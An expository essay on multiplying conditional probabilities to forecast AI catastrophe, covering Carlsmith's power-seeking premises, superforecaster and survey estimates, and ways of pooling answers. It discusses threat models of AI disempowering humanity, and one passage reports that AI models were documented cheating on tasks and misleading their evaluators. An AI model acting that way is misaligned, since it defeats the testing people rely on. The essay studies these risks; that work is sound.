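A forecaster can know that her factors should be conditional and still get them wrong, because imagining a surprise tends to change her mind less than experiencing it. Yudkowsky accused Kaufman of multiplying unconditional probabilities. Kaufman replied that each of his numbers assumed nothing earlier had gone wrong, and that he had said so in a footnote. For example, he thought it fairly unlikely that simulating a revived person would cost too much, since a society able to attempt it would probably have very cheap computers.

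A commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought Kaufman had probably still not adjusted enough. Kaufman's numbers gave about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, one explanation would be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would also make most of the later failures less likely. Kaufman had about 30 estimates to adjust in this way. He agrees that this is very hard and is a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

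*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that poor conditioning matters more than omitted routes. Its author is 75% confident that the post's claims are largely correct. Part of the argument is that one general belief often affects several estimates. For example, someone who doubts that commercial incentives can overpower caution will give low probabilities both to companies building dangerous AI and to their releasing it. If companies do build it, she should question that belief and raise her estimate for release, just as each step that happened in the two-world example made the hard world more likely. This is difficult in practice because she may not have noticed that both estimates depended on the same belief.

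The post also argues that people often write out a chain because they disagree with somebody, so each step that happens is evidence that the other person understands the subject better. Suppose a trader bets against the market and loses money on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. On Thursday she should hesitate to bet against it on Boeing, even if her reasons for the four trades are unrelated, because she has learned that the market tends to be right when she disagrees with it.

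The post supports this with a mathematical result about logical inductors, which are idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them as they compute for longer. Suppose a simple procedure keeps producing statements that are consistent with what the reasoner already accepts. As the list grows, the reasoner's probability for the next statement, given that all the earlier ones are true, approaches 1. This holds even if the statements are logically unrelated and each seems unlikely by itself, because the reasoner in effect learns to rely on the procedure that produces them.

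The theorem supports the direction of the argument but not the size of the effect, because it describes what happens as the list grows without limit, and a chain about AI may have only six steps. The comparison with the stock market also gives too much credit to people who predict an AI catastrophe. The market has a long record on thousands of companies, while a person who predicts catastrophe may have been right about only a few early steps.

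The post's author had often seen people claim that multiplying stages gives low answers in practice, but had found no good evidence for it. The post does offer one piece of data. Among the reviewers who put their own probabilities on Carlsmith's premises, 13 of the 15 correlations between answers to different stages were positive. The author warns readers to put almost no weight on this, because reviewers who disagree about AI in general would produce positive correlations even if each of them conditioned perfectly.

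### Routes that skip a step

A chain that ends in C gives P(A and B and C), the probability that all three steps happen. A forecaster who wants P(C) also has to count the cases in which C happens without A, without B or without either. The chain is therefore a lower limit on P(C). How far it falls short depends on how likely it is that C, if it happens, comes about by the listed route:

P(C) = P(A and B and C) / P(A and B | C)

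For example, let A be that a company trains a model with harmful goals, B that the company releases it, and C that an AI system causes a disaster. The chain leaves out disasters that happen in other ways, such as one caused by a model that thieves stole before release. If the chain comes to 6%, and this route accounts for 60% of the total probability of disaster, then P(C) is 6%/0.6, or 10%.

Multiplying the probabilities of five premises counts only the case where all five are true and leaves out the other 31 combinations of true and false. *Multiple stages of fallacy* argues that most of those combinations are very unlikely in a well-chosen chain, because the conclusion could hardly come true without the premises. Carlsmith makes a similar argument about his own report. He accepts that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises is false, for instance if people build dangerous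 systems out of scientific curiosity rather than because of strong incentives. But he doesn't think such cases make up more than about half the risk, so including them would at most double his estimate.

The omission was even smaller in the two chains that Yudkowsky criticized. Kaufman gives less than 0.1% to reviving the body, the main alternative to scanning a frozen brain. Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the party convention, so the last stage in Silver's chain was almost automatic. Increasing that factor from 50% to 95% would have raised Silver's product only from 1.6% to 3.0%. By comparison, ignoring a shared cause in the four-step example made the product too low by a factor of 4.7.

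Omitted routes matter more when readers treat a narrow chain as the answer to a broad question. The blogger's 2.6% covers only AI with harmful goals. Harms notes that it leaves out people using a superintelligence to do something terrible, which the blogger separately put at 8%. Reading 2.6% as the total risk from AI therefore understates that risk by a factor of about four on the blogger's own numbers.

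Modellers can also include the alternatives inside a step. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models an attack as a series of stages, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones succeeded. If an attacker can complete a stage by several routes, the model uses

P(stage) = 1 − (1 − P(route 1)) × (1 − P(route 2)) × …

If an attacker has three routes through a stage, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 49%. This calculation assumes the routes are independent. If all three depend on the attacker having the same skill, the chance could be as low as 20%.

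### Whether to split the claim at all

The chain rule is exact, so if every step is necessary and the answer is wrong, at least one input must be wrong, and a forecaster could correct it. Yudkowsky says he has never used this style of reasoning and advises others not to, but his three reasons describe ways to get the inputs or the list of steps wrong. They don't show that a direct estimate would be better.

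*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) multiplies a long list of factors and concedes that "small probabilities are nearly guaranteed" once a reader accepts this structure. It defends the result by arguing that its factors are truly conditional and its steps are general enough to cover many technical routes. It also gives conditional probabilities for 2100 and attributes the low figure for 2043 to lack of time. If the product for 2100 is much higher, the number of steps can't be the only reason the 2043 figure is low. Every factor could still be somewhat too low at both dates.

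Carlsmith replies that not splitting a claim into steps can hide how many things it requires. Someone who gives a 30% chance to an AI takeover may never have considered that companies would have to build the systems, fail to control them and release them anyway. People often overestimate the probability of events that need several steps, as the betting and Linda experiments found. Carlsmith adds that people argue from many premises all the time, usually without numbers. He reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as a chain of this kind and says that the missing numbers leave its implied risk unclear. For readers who worry about long chains, he added an appendix to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that restates the argument with fewer premises.

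Kaufman thinks the method generally works well, and that two alleged failures can't settle the matter. His example is the conversion funnel, which businesses use to predict sales from the share of people who complete each step towards a purchase. He says these predictions are much more accurate than guessing the overall rate.

A business can measure conditional probabilities that forecasters of AI catastrophe have to imagine. If 500 of 10,000 visitors to a website put something in their basket and 200 of those pay, the second factor is 40%, measured only among people who have already taken the first step. A commenter on a Facebook post of Kaufman's gave an example closer to AI forecasting, recalling that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used multi-stage estimates all the time. But this is one person's memory, with no scores to support it.

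### The same errors in arguments for high risk

A commenter on Harms's essay, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, points out that if catastrophe requires every step to happen, one failed step is enough to prevent it. The blogger's five stages are therefore five chances of escape, and adding a sixth could only have lowered the estimated risk. A pessimist can likewise raise the estimate by listing more routes to catastrophe. Ten routes with a 10% chance each give a total of 65% if they are independent, but only 10% if either all of them happen or none do. Hedging also raises the total. If each of ten independent routes really has a 1% chance but the pessimist says 10% to be cautious, the total comes to 65% instead of just under 10%.

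Carlsmith's report includes a disjunctive argument of this kind. The more organisations can build dangerous systems, the more likely it is that at least one will be careless. But he notes that the systems' safety may be correlated, for example because making them safe turns out to be easy for everyone, and more developers would then add much less risk.

Pessimists can also multiply a long chain of conditions, by treating safety as the event that needs many steps. Suppose a pessimist argues that 24 things will change when AI becomes too powerful for people to correct, and that developers must handle all of them on the first attempt. If developers have a 95% chance of handling each one, their chance of handling them all is 0.95²⁴, or 29%. An optimist who puts the overall chance at 90% would need 99.6% for every step, which sounds absurdly confident. She can reply that this is the multiple-stage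 fallacy again, and that the 24 problems aren't independent because one good method could solve most of them.

Harms gives a more extreme example of what goes wrong when people fill in a plausible number for each stage. Humanity has to survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a century. A 99% chance of surviving each year seems generous, but it implies a 63% chance of extinction over the century. The estimate for 2093 should assume that humanity has already lived with superintelligence for 67 years, which would be strong evidence that it can continue to. If the chance of survival is 99.99% a year, the risk over the century is 1%.

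Harms nevertheless uses a chain when he argues against the blogger's 60% estimate for a shutdown after a near-miss. The AI would have to be frightening, and people would have to notice, unite against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. He assigns each of the five steps 80%, as the blogger did in an illustration, and gets about one in three. But people who had united against an AI and beaten it would be much more likely than usual to support a ban, so the probability of the last step might be far higher than 80%.

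Image generators are a test of the optimist's reply about the 24 problems. They now make good pictures, and the separate abilities this required, such as drawing hands and birds, composing a scene and choosing pleasing colours, improved largely together. A sceptic who had multiplied the chances of learning each one could have concluded that they would never succeed. The pessimist can answer that developers improved image generators over many versions, and that a bad picture does little harm. If a powerful AI allows no second attempt, each of the 24 steps is less likely to succeed. But the steps still share causes, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would understate the chance that all 24 succeed.

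## Two chains for AI: six premises on power-seeking and ten on transformative AI

The best-known chain of probabilities about AI catastrophe has six premises, whose probabilities its author multiplied to get about 5%. Another has ten factors and gives a 0.4% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all human work by 2043. Other people have given their own probabilities for both chains or criticized how the chains were built.

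### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in April 2021, when he worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He considers AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware, which he calls APS systems. "Advanced" means that they beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. "Planning" means that they make plans and carry them out. "Strategically aware" means that they understand the world well enough to see what they could do with more power over people.

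All six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each number assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
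| 4. Some deployed APS systems do seek power in this way, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth | 95% |

The product is 5.1%. Carlsmith says he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises.

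Carlsmith's second premise, to which he gives 80%, is that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems, a much narrower category than AI agents. Readers sometimes misunderstand it. One critic described it as an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI, and withdrew the remark when corrected. Most of the remaining 20% covers futures in which planning and strategic awareness turn out not to be very useful, so collections of specialised systems do the work instead. Carlsmith also uses "incentives" in an unusual sense. If people want tables and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, he counts that as an incentive to make flammable tables, even though buyers would prefer safe ones.

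In the argument that followed the correction, one person thought current spending on AI already satisfied any reasonable version of the premise. Another put its probability at 90% to 95%, because some other design might be more competitive by the time APS systems become feasible.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. He left the 2021 numbers for the premises in place, but raising each of the first five by only 15% of its value, for example from 40% to 46%, would double the product. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

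In the three-premise version in the appendix, Carlsmith gives 65% to APS systems being feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and 20% to the dangerous ones causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, slightly lower than with six premises. If reluctance to use high numbers had lowered the six-premise estimate, merging the steps should have raised it. But this is a weak test, because Carlsmith knew his first answer, was used to thinking in six steps and tried to keep his numbers consistent.

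### Reviewers with the same total and different reasons

Twelve reviewers, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, gave their own overall probabilities of catastrophe by 2070. These ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to at least 77% (Nate Soares of MIRI). The median was between 2% and 3.5%.

Most of the difference between Thorstad's estimate and Carlsmith's comes from two premises. Thorstad gave 0.1% to the third and 0.5% to the fifth, while Carlsmith gave 40% to each. Replacing just those two answers with Carlsmith's raises Thorstad's product to 0.7%.

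The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous reviewer both arrived at 2%, but they disagreed on nearly every premise. Wallace gave a 10% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, and a 95% chance of trillion-dollar failures if the first three premises held. The anonymous reviewer gave 90% and 10% for the same two premises. If APS systems appeared next year, Wallace would have to raise his total about tenfold, while the reviewer's would hardly change.

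### Whether catastrophe or survival needs many things to go right

Soares argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith's total may be due mostly to the multiple-stage fallacy. Multiplying six steps at 50% each gives about 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%. Carlsmith's total of 5% lies between them.

That could be a coincidence, since Carlsmith's six numbers range from 40% to 95% and he gives a separate reason for each. Soares's answers are better evidence that the number of steps matters. He gave the premises in the three-premise version 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then guessed that his quick answers to the six-premise version would give a lower result, and they gave 69%. The extra premises lowered his estimate by eight percentage points even though he was watching for the effect, but at these probabilities that changes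 little.

His second objection is that Carlsmith lists conditions for catastrophe but should also list conditions for survival. He suggests that humanity might need, for example, at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who take the problem seriously and are competent to solve it. If a cautious person gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival would be 22.5%.

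Carlsmith replies that survival doesn't strictly require all three conditions. Humanity might survive with only 15 years to prepare, or with mediocre researchers if the problem is easy. If meeting all three conditions guarantees survival, and missing at least one still leaves a 50% chance, the chance of survival is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.5, or 61%. The 50% is invented, but any version of Soares's argument needs such a number, and it matters more than the other three probabilities.

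Eli Lifland, a forecaster who gave a total of 30%, made a similar objection. He compared the problem to a board game, where good players think about which positions would help them win, and said people should likewise ask what a safe future would look like. A safe future would require that no developer anywhere releases a system that takes power. A reader of Carlsmith's premises tends to imagine one company and one system, and so gives too little weight to how many developers there could be. Carlsmith agreed that this kind of safety is necessary, but thought estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too much else, such as people misusing AI that works as intended.

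The probabilities of catastrophe and survival have to add up to 100%, whichever one a forecaster breaks into factors, so the two lists are a useful check on each other. A forecaster who gets 5% for catastrophe from Carlsmith's list and 22.5% for survival from Soares's has contradicted herself. She has to decide whether the six steps are more likely than she thought or the three conditions are less necessary.

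### What the superforecasters gave

The forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters about Carlsmith's premises. They answered individually in September 2022, then debated as a team and gave final answers in May 2023. The table shows the median final answers beside Carlsmith's, with the cumulative product after each premise.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's product so far | Superforecasters' product so far |
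|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the last three much lower ones. Carlsmith and the superforecasters nearly agree on the chance that power-seeking AI will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. They disagree mainly about whether the problem would then grow until people lost control for good, which Carlsmith gives a 40% chance and the superforecasters give 5%.

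The last premise widens the gap, but it is largely a question of values. Being good at predicting elections or wars gives a forecaster no special authority on whether a future run by AI would be bad. Without that premise, the products differ by a factor of about ten.

When Good Judgment asked superforecasters for the probability that all six premises were true, their median answer was 1%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. That 1% is five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. The two figures needn't match, because the median of several people's overall probabilities generally differs from the product of their median answers on each premise. In the first round, the median overall probability was 0.3%, lower than the 0.9% product of the medians.

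Some individuals' totals were also far from the product of their own answers. One superforecaster's six numbers multiply to 0.4%, but he gave a total of 15%. Another's multiply to 0.007%, and he gave 5%. They may have included other routes to catastrophe, or judged the product too low and trusted their direct estimate instead. Either way, the 1% is not simply the product of Carlsmith's six premises with different probabilities.

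The superforecasters answered separate questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). They gave a 40% chance that it would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200.

This 6% is not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, because only the 6% is conditional on AGI arriving by 2070. Given that APS systems are feasible, Carlsmith's estimate is 5.1%/0.65, or 7.9%. The superforecasters' equivalent is roughly 1%/0.8, or 1.25%, which is about a sixth of Carlsmith's. These two estimates are comparable because they concern the same systems, the same six premises and the same date.

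Their 1.25% and 6% estimates are compatible. The 6% covers 130 more years and any loss of control, whether or not the six premises hold. It also concerns AGI, which they must consider harder to build than an APS system, because they gave AGI a 40% chance of being built by the same year for which they gave APS systems 80%.

Multiplying 40% by 6% gives about a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and leads to catastrophe by 2200. This leaves out AGI that arrives after 2070, so the forecasters' estimate of total risk up to 2200 could be higher. The 2.4% also doesn't show how much of the risk falls before 2070. A forecaster could expect nearly all of it in the 22nd century.

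Carlsmith read the superforecasters' reviews and changed his mind only a little. Their written arguments didn't persuade him, and he wasn't sure how much to trust their numbers on questions so far in the future.

### Ten factors for transformative AI by 2043

In June 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated the chance of transformative AGI by 2043. They used a demanding definition from Open Philanthropy, which requires AI to be able to do nearly all human work at the cost of a human worker or less. Each of their ten factors is conditional on the ones before it.

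| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Companies build good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Harm or delay caused by AI itself does not | 90% |
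| War does not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The five technical factors alone multiply to 1.1%, so the chain would give a very low probability even without wars, pandemics or new laws. The geometric mean of the ten factors is 58%, and it would have to be above 79% for the product to exceed 10%.

The two forecasters defend their numbers as properly conditional. Their 46% for chips, for instance, assumes that the algorithms and robots already exist and that running costs are already low, which would give companies a huge incentive to build factories. They say the figure would be much lower without that assumption. For disasters, they say each factor is the chance of avoiding a delay past 2043, not the chance of avoiding the disaster itself. They think most wars and depressions would not delay AI that long.

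Their conditioning was less thorough in places. They put the ordinary chance of a severe depression over 20 years at 10%, and used the same figure for a world on its way to transformative AI, where one might expect an investment boom. Another reader complained that the list counts only bad effects. A war over Taiwan could destroy chip factories, but it could also lead governments to spend heavily on AI. The table has a line for the first possibility, but the second can be included only through the other factors, if at all.

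A deeper objection is that many of these factors are sources of delay, which add up, rather than separate conditions that must all be met. Suppose the arrival date depends on five independent delays, each distributed symmetrically around its expected length, and AI arrives by 2043 if their total is no longer than expected. The chance is 50%, because a short delay can make up for a long one. A forecaster who requires all five to be no longer than expected gets 1 in 32, or 3%. Making the factors conditional doesn't solve this, because the error is treating each one as necessary when, for example, very cheap chips can make up for inefficient algorithms and excellent AI can make up for mediocre robots.

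Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that the main disagreement was probably over how quickly AI would speed up its own development. They accepted that if this happened quickly, their factors would look too low and too independent. They also said they would have given higher probabilities for looser definitions, such as AI that more than doubles world output.

Three and a half years later, some of the factors have clearly moved. The 60% for algorithms now looks low. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and has advanced a long way since. The cost of running a model of any given ability has also fallen steeply, which supports an estimate above 16%, although nobody can price work that AI can't yet do. The example for learning speed was self-driving cars, which were learning to drive more slowly than teenagers do. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American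 cities, but getting there took many years and large fleets, so this case is evidence both for and against fast learning. Progress in software is weaker evidence about robots.

The passage of time has mattered less. The last three factors in the table, the chances of not being derailed by war, pandemics or depressions, multiply to 60%. If those risks are spread evenly over the period, getting through the first three and a half years without derailment raises that to only about 66%.

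Suppose an optimist now gives 90% to algorithms, 60% to learning speed, 40% to cost, 80% to robots and 70% to chips, and uses the 66%. The product is about 5%, more than ten times the original but still low. But some of the numbers she left alone should also rise, because most of the other factors depend on how early the algorithms arrive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noted that if the algorithms came in 2038, only a few years would remain to train AI for every job, whereas if they already existed, training time would not be an obstacle. Their 40% for learning speed averages over early and late arrivals, as do their chances of derailment, since a five-year delay is harmless if there are ten years to spare.

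### If Carlsmith's first premise is already true

The same problem arises for anyone who updates Carlsmith's chain. His first premise requires only systems that plan, understand what power would bring them and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, not AI that can do every job. A forecaster might reasonably decide in late 2026 that such systems exist. Raising his 65% for this premise to 100% increases the product from 5.1% to 7.9%, if the other five numbers stay the same.

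The second premise should probably be higher than 80%. Most of Carlsmith's doubt was about whether planning and strategic awareness would be useful enough for companies to want them, and if companies are already paying heavily for systems that have both, little of that doubt remains. With the first two premises at 100%, the product is 9.9%.

The probabilities of the remaining premises depend on both whether and when the first one came true. Carlsmith's 7.9% is an average over every arrival date up to 2070. Suppose early and late arrivals were equally likely, with an 11% chance of catastrophe by 2070 after an early arrival and 4.8% after a late one. The average is 7.9%, but a forecaster who learns that the systems arrived early should estimate 11%.

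There are good reasons to expect a difference in that direction. Carlsmith was hopeful about the third premise partly because 50 years is a long time to work on the problem. An arrival by 2026 also leaves 44 years for a failure to happen before his deadline, compared with five for an arrival in 2065. In their exchange, Soares told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070. On the other side, if APS systems have already been in use for a while without causing anything close to a trillion dollars of damage, that is some evidence against the fourth premise, though not much after so short a time.

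How AI models behave is also evidence about the third premise. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before release, unless they deceived their testers. He was unsure how common such deception would be. By 2026 researchers had documented models that cheated on tasks and models that misled their evaluators. Suppose a forecaster thinks these findings are twice as likely if the third premise is true as if it is false. Her odds go from 40:60 to 80:60, so her probability rises from 40% to 57%, and the product rises from 9.9% to 14.1%.

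This evidence is easy to overstate. A model may cheat on a programming test to get a better score without having any tendency to seek power over people. Researchers caught the known cases, so testing works at least some of the time. The factor of two is a guess, and someone who thinks such behaviour was likely either way should use a factor close to one.

The same behaviour may also make the fourth premise less likely. Carlsmith gave it a 35% chance of being false, partly because he expected smaller failures to come first and people to respond to them. If visible misbehaviour makes developers and governments more careful, the forecaster might cut her probability for this premise from 65% to 45%. Her product would then fall back from 14.1% to 9.8%, almost where it was before she considered the evidence.

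| Change | Product |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's numbers from 2021 | 5.1% |
| First premise taken as true | 7.9% |
| Second premise also taken as true | 9.9% |
| Third premise raised from 40% to 57% | 14.1% |
| Fourth premise cut from 65% to 45% | 9.8% |

Soares would not make the last change. He pointed out that the coronavirus pandemic was a ten-trillion-dollar warning about biological risks, and governments still hadn't banned research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but he thought the strong public reactions to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were also instructive. He thought an AI disaster that killed millions would lead to research bans and intense international cooperation.

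Soares also thinks few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to disempower humanity, so a warning of that size may never come. If he is right, the probability of the fifth premise given the fourth should be well above 40%. Carlsmith told him he had been considering revising it for this reason. Raising it to 60% in the last row of the table would bring the overall probability to 14.7%.

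## A survey that shows the size of the correlation effect

When several people estimate the probabilities in the same chain, the method of combining their answers can change the result about tenfold. For *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), the health economist Alex Bates, writing online as Froolow, asked 42 people about a chain much like Carlsmith's. He reported a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but other ways of combining the same answers give 9.6%, 17.3% and 18.7%. Some of that difference comes from correlation between each person's answers, and the survey gives a rough idea of how much.

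### An average that misleads

The method comes from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), which tries to explain why we see no alien civilisations when calculations suggest there should be many. Those calculations usually multiply the seven factors of the Drake equation, which include the rate at which stars form, the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, and how long a civilisation stays detectable. Most researchers use a single best guess for each factor.

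Sandberg and colleagues use an invented example to show how multiplying averages can mislead. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilisation, and each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Each factor averages 0.1, so the product of the averages is one in a billion. At that rate, a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But when they drew all nine factors at random many times, the galaxy had no civilisations 21% of the time.

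The average of 100 is correct, because the factors are independent. But most of it comes from the small share of draws in which several factors are high together. The median draw gives about nine civilisations, and about a quarter of the draws give an expected number below one.

They then did the same with real estimates from dozens of published calculations. They drew one published value at random for each of the seven factors, multiplied the values and repeated this many times. The results had a mean of 53 million civilisations and a median of 100, and 30% were below one. Someone who knew only the mean would think an empty galaxy practically impossible. Bates quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison with a coin toss that decides whether God creates 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The average is 5 billion, but there is a 50% chance of none.

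Drawing each factor separately assumes that the factors are uncorrelated. Sandberg and colleagues tested two possible shared causes, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts, and found that they made only a modest difference. But they also mention a complaint that results from the Drake equation depend heavily on whether the author is an optimist or a pessimist. Drawing factors separately can combine one factor from an optimist with the next from a pessimist, which loses the correlation caused by each author's outlook, and this matters more in a survey about AI.

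### Forty-two people and 5,000 products

Bates recruited respondents from online communities interested in AI risk, and 14 of the 42 described themselves as at least marginally expert. He asked respondents to assume that artificial general intelligence had been invented, and he set no deadline for the catastrophe. He also added a step to exclude disasters that people deliberately tell an AI to cause.

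| Step, given the earlier ones | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| It gets the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
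| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct estimate of the whole event | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Every line except the product is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate one, we convert each of the n answers from a probability to odds, multiply the odds, take the nth root and convert the result back to a probability. For 10% and 50%, the odds are 1/9 and 1, and the square root of their product is 1/3, which converts back to 25%. The arithmetic mean is 30%.

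Bates then applied the aliens method. For each of 5,000 simulated forecasts, he drew an answer to each of the six questions separately, so the answers could come from different people, and multiplied them. About half of the products were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. Their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%.

He attributes the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% to uncertainty about the steps, arguing that high draws can't make up for low ones. For example, four draws of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth draw of 100% can't raise that. This is true, but it doesn't make the average product lower than the product of the averages. The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 products was 9.6%. When a commenter asked him to multiply the arithmetic means of the six steps without a simulation, he got 9.7%. The two figures had to be close because independent draws have no covariance.

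The big fall comes from taking the geometric mean after multiplying the steps instead of before. The geometric mean gives more weight than the arithmetic mean to answers near 0% or 100%. Many answers to the single steps were near 100%, so it raises the averages for those steps. For example, it averages 50% and 99% to 91%, while the arithmetic mean is 74.5%. Many of the products were near zero, so it lowers their average.

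### Keeping each person's answers together

Another commenter suggested a test for correlation. If people's answers to the six questions are unrelated, multiplying each person's own six answers should give much the same distribution as multiplying answers from different people. When Bates tried this, the arithmetic mean was about 17.3% for respondents' own products and 9.6% for products that mixed different people's answers. The geometric means were 2.3% and 1.6%.

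The 7.7-point gap between the arithmetic means estimates the covariance that mixing removes. Both calculations use the same answers to each question, so the average for each step is the same, and they differ only in which answers are multiplied together. People who gave one step a high probability tended to give other steps high probabilities too, and mixing combines their high answers with other people's low ones.

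This is clearest in the very low answers. Five people gave one answer below 10%, two people gave two, two gave three, and one gave four. So 10 people, or 24% of respondents, gave all 19 of these answers. If the 19 had been spread at random among all the answers, about 38% of people would have had at least one, and we would expect fewer than one person to have three or more, but three people did. A single answer below 10% is enough to make a product small, so mixing answers across respondents produces more small products than the respondents' own sets of answers did.

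The correlation barely affects geometric means. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and the average of a sum doesn't depend on which terms go together, so mixing can't change the geometric mean of the probabilities. It can change the geometric mean of the odds, because odds are much larger than probabilities for someone whose product is near 100%. That probably explains part of the difference between 1.6% and 2.3%. A reader who saw only those two figures might wrongly conclude that correlation hardly matters.

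The 7.7 points are a rough estimate because some people skipped questions and the sample is small. The simulation draws only from the answers people gave, but calculating a person's own product requires all six answers. If the spreadsheet skipped blanks when multiplying, it in effect treated them as 100%, which would make the 17.3% too high. With only 42 people, one person with a product of 90% adds about two percentage points to the average.

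Bates acknowledged that mixing might cut the result roughly in half, but thought this acceptable when the uncertainty covers orders of magnitude. The effect matters more for the purpose of his essay, because he was entering a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the risk at 15% and had said a figure of 3% would greatly change its plans. The 1.6% result is below that threshold, while 17.3% is close to the fund's own estimate.

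His survey also contains a larger discrepancy than the one he set out to explain. He thought people's answers were consistent because the direct estimate of 23.2% was close to the product of 18.7%. But the 23.2% is the geometric mean of people's overall estimates, so it should be compared with the geometric mean of their own products, which is 2.3%. By that measure, respondents typically gave the whole event about ten times the probability that their own six answers implied. Part of this gap may come from how he handled zeros. He changed every answer of 0% to 1%, so a direct estimate of zero counted as 1%, while someone who answered 0% to three steps could still have a product of one in a million. The survey can't show whether the direct estimates were too high or the products too low.

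### Aida and Bjorn

A commenter illustrated the problem with two people. Aida gives each of six steps a 10% chance, so her total is one in a million. Bjorn gives each step a 99% chance, so his total is 94%. If we trust them equally and average their totals, we get 47%. If we instead average their answers to each step first, we get 54.5% for each step and a total of 2.6%.

The correct figure is 47% if one of them is right about every step and we don't know which, but 2.6% if a separate coin toss decides who is right about each step.

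Each step that happens is evidence about which of them is right, as in the earlier example of an easy and a hard world. If one of them is right about every step, the first step happening raises the chance that it is Bjorn from 50% to 91%.

The geometric mean of the odds of their totals is 0.4%. Whether to pool people's answers before or after multiplying is therefore a separate choice from which mean to use. The table shows every combination of the two, along with random mixing.

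| Method | Survey, arithmetic | Survey, geometric | Aida and Bjorn, arithmetic | Aida and Bjorn, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average each step, then multiply | 9.7% | 18.7% | 2.6% | 20.6% |
| Mix answers at random, multiply, then average | 9.6% | 1.6% | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then average | 17.3% | 2.3% | 47% | 0.4% |

With arithmetic means, mixing different people's answers across steps gives the same result as averaging each step before multiplying. Keeping each person's answers together gives a higher result. With geometric means, pooling before multiplying gives a much higher result than pooling afterwards. Bates's comparison of 18.7% with 1.6% changes the order of pooling and multiplying, so it can't isolate the effect of uncertainty.

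Real disagreements are more complicated than either story about Aida and Bjorn. Aida may be right about how governments will react, and Bjorn may be right about how hard the technical problem is. The answer should then lie somewhere between 2.6% and 47%. An analyst can at least preserve the correlations in a survey by sampling one respondent at a time and using all of that person's answers.

### Arithmetic or geometric means

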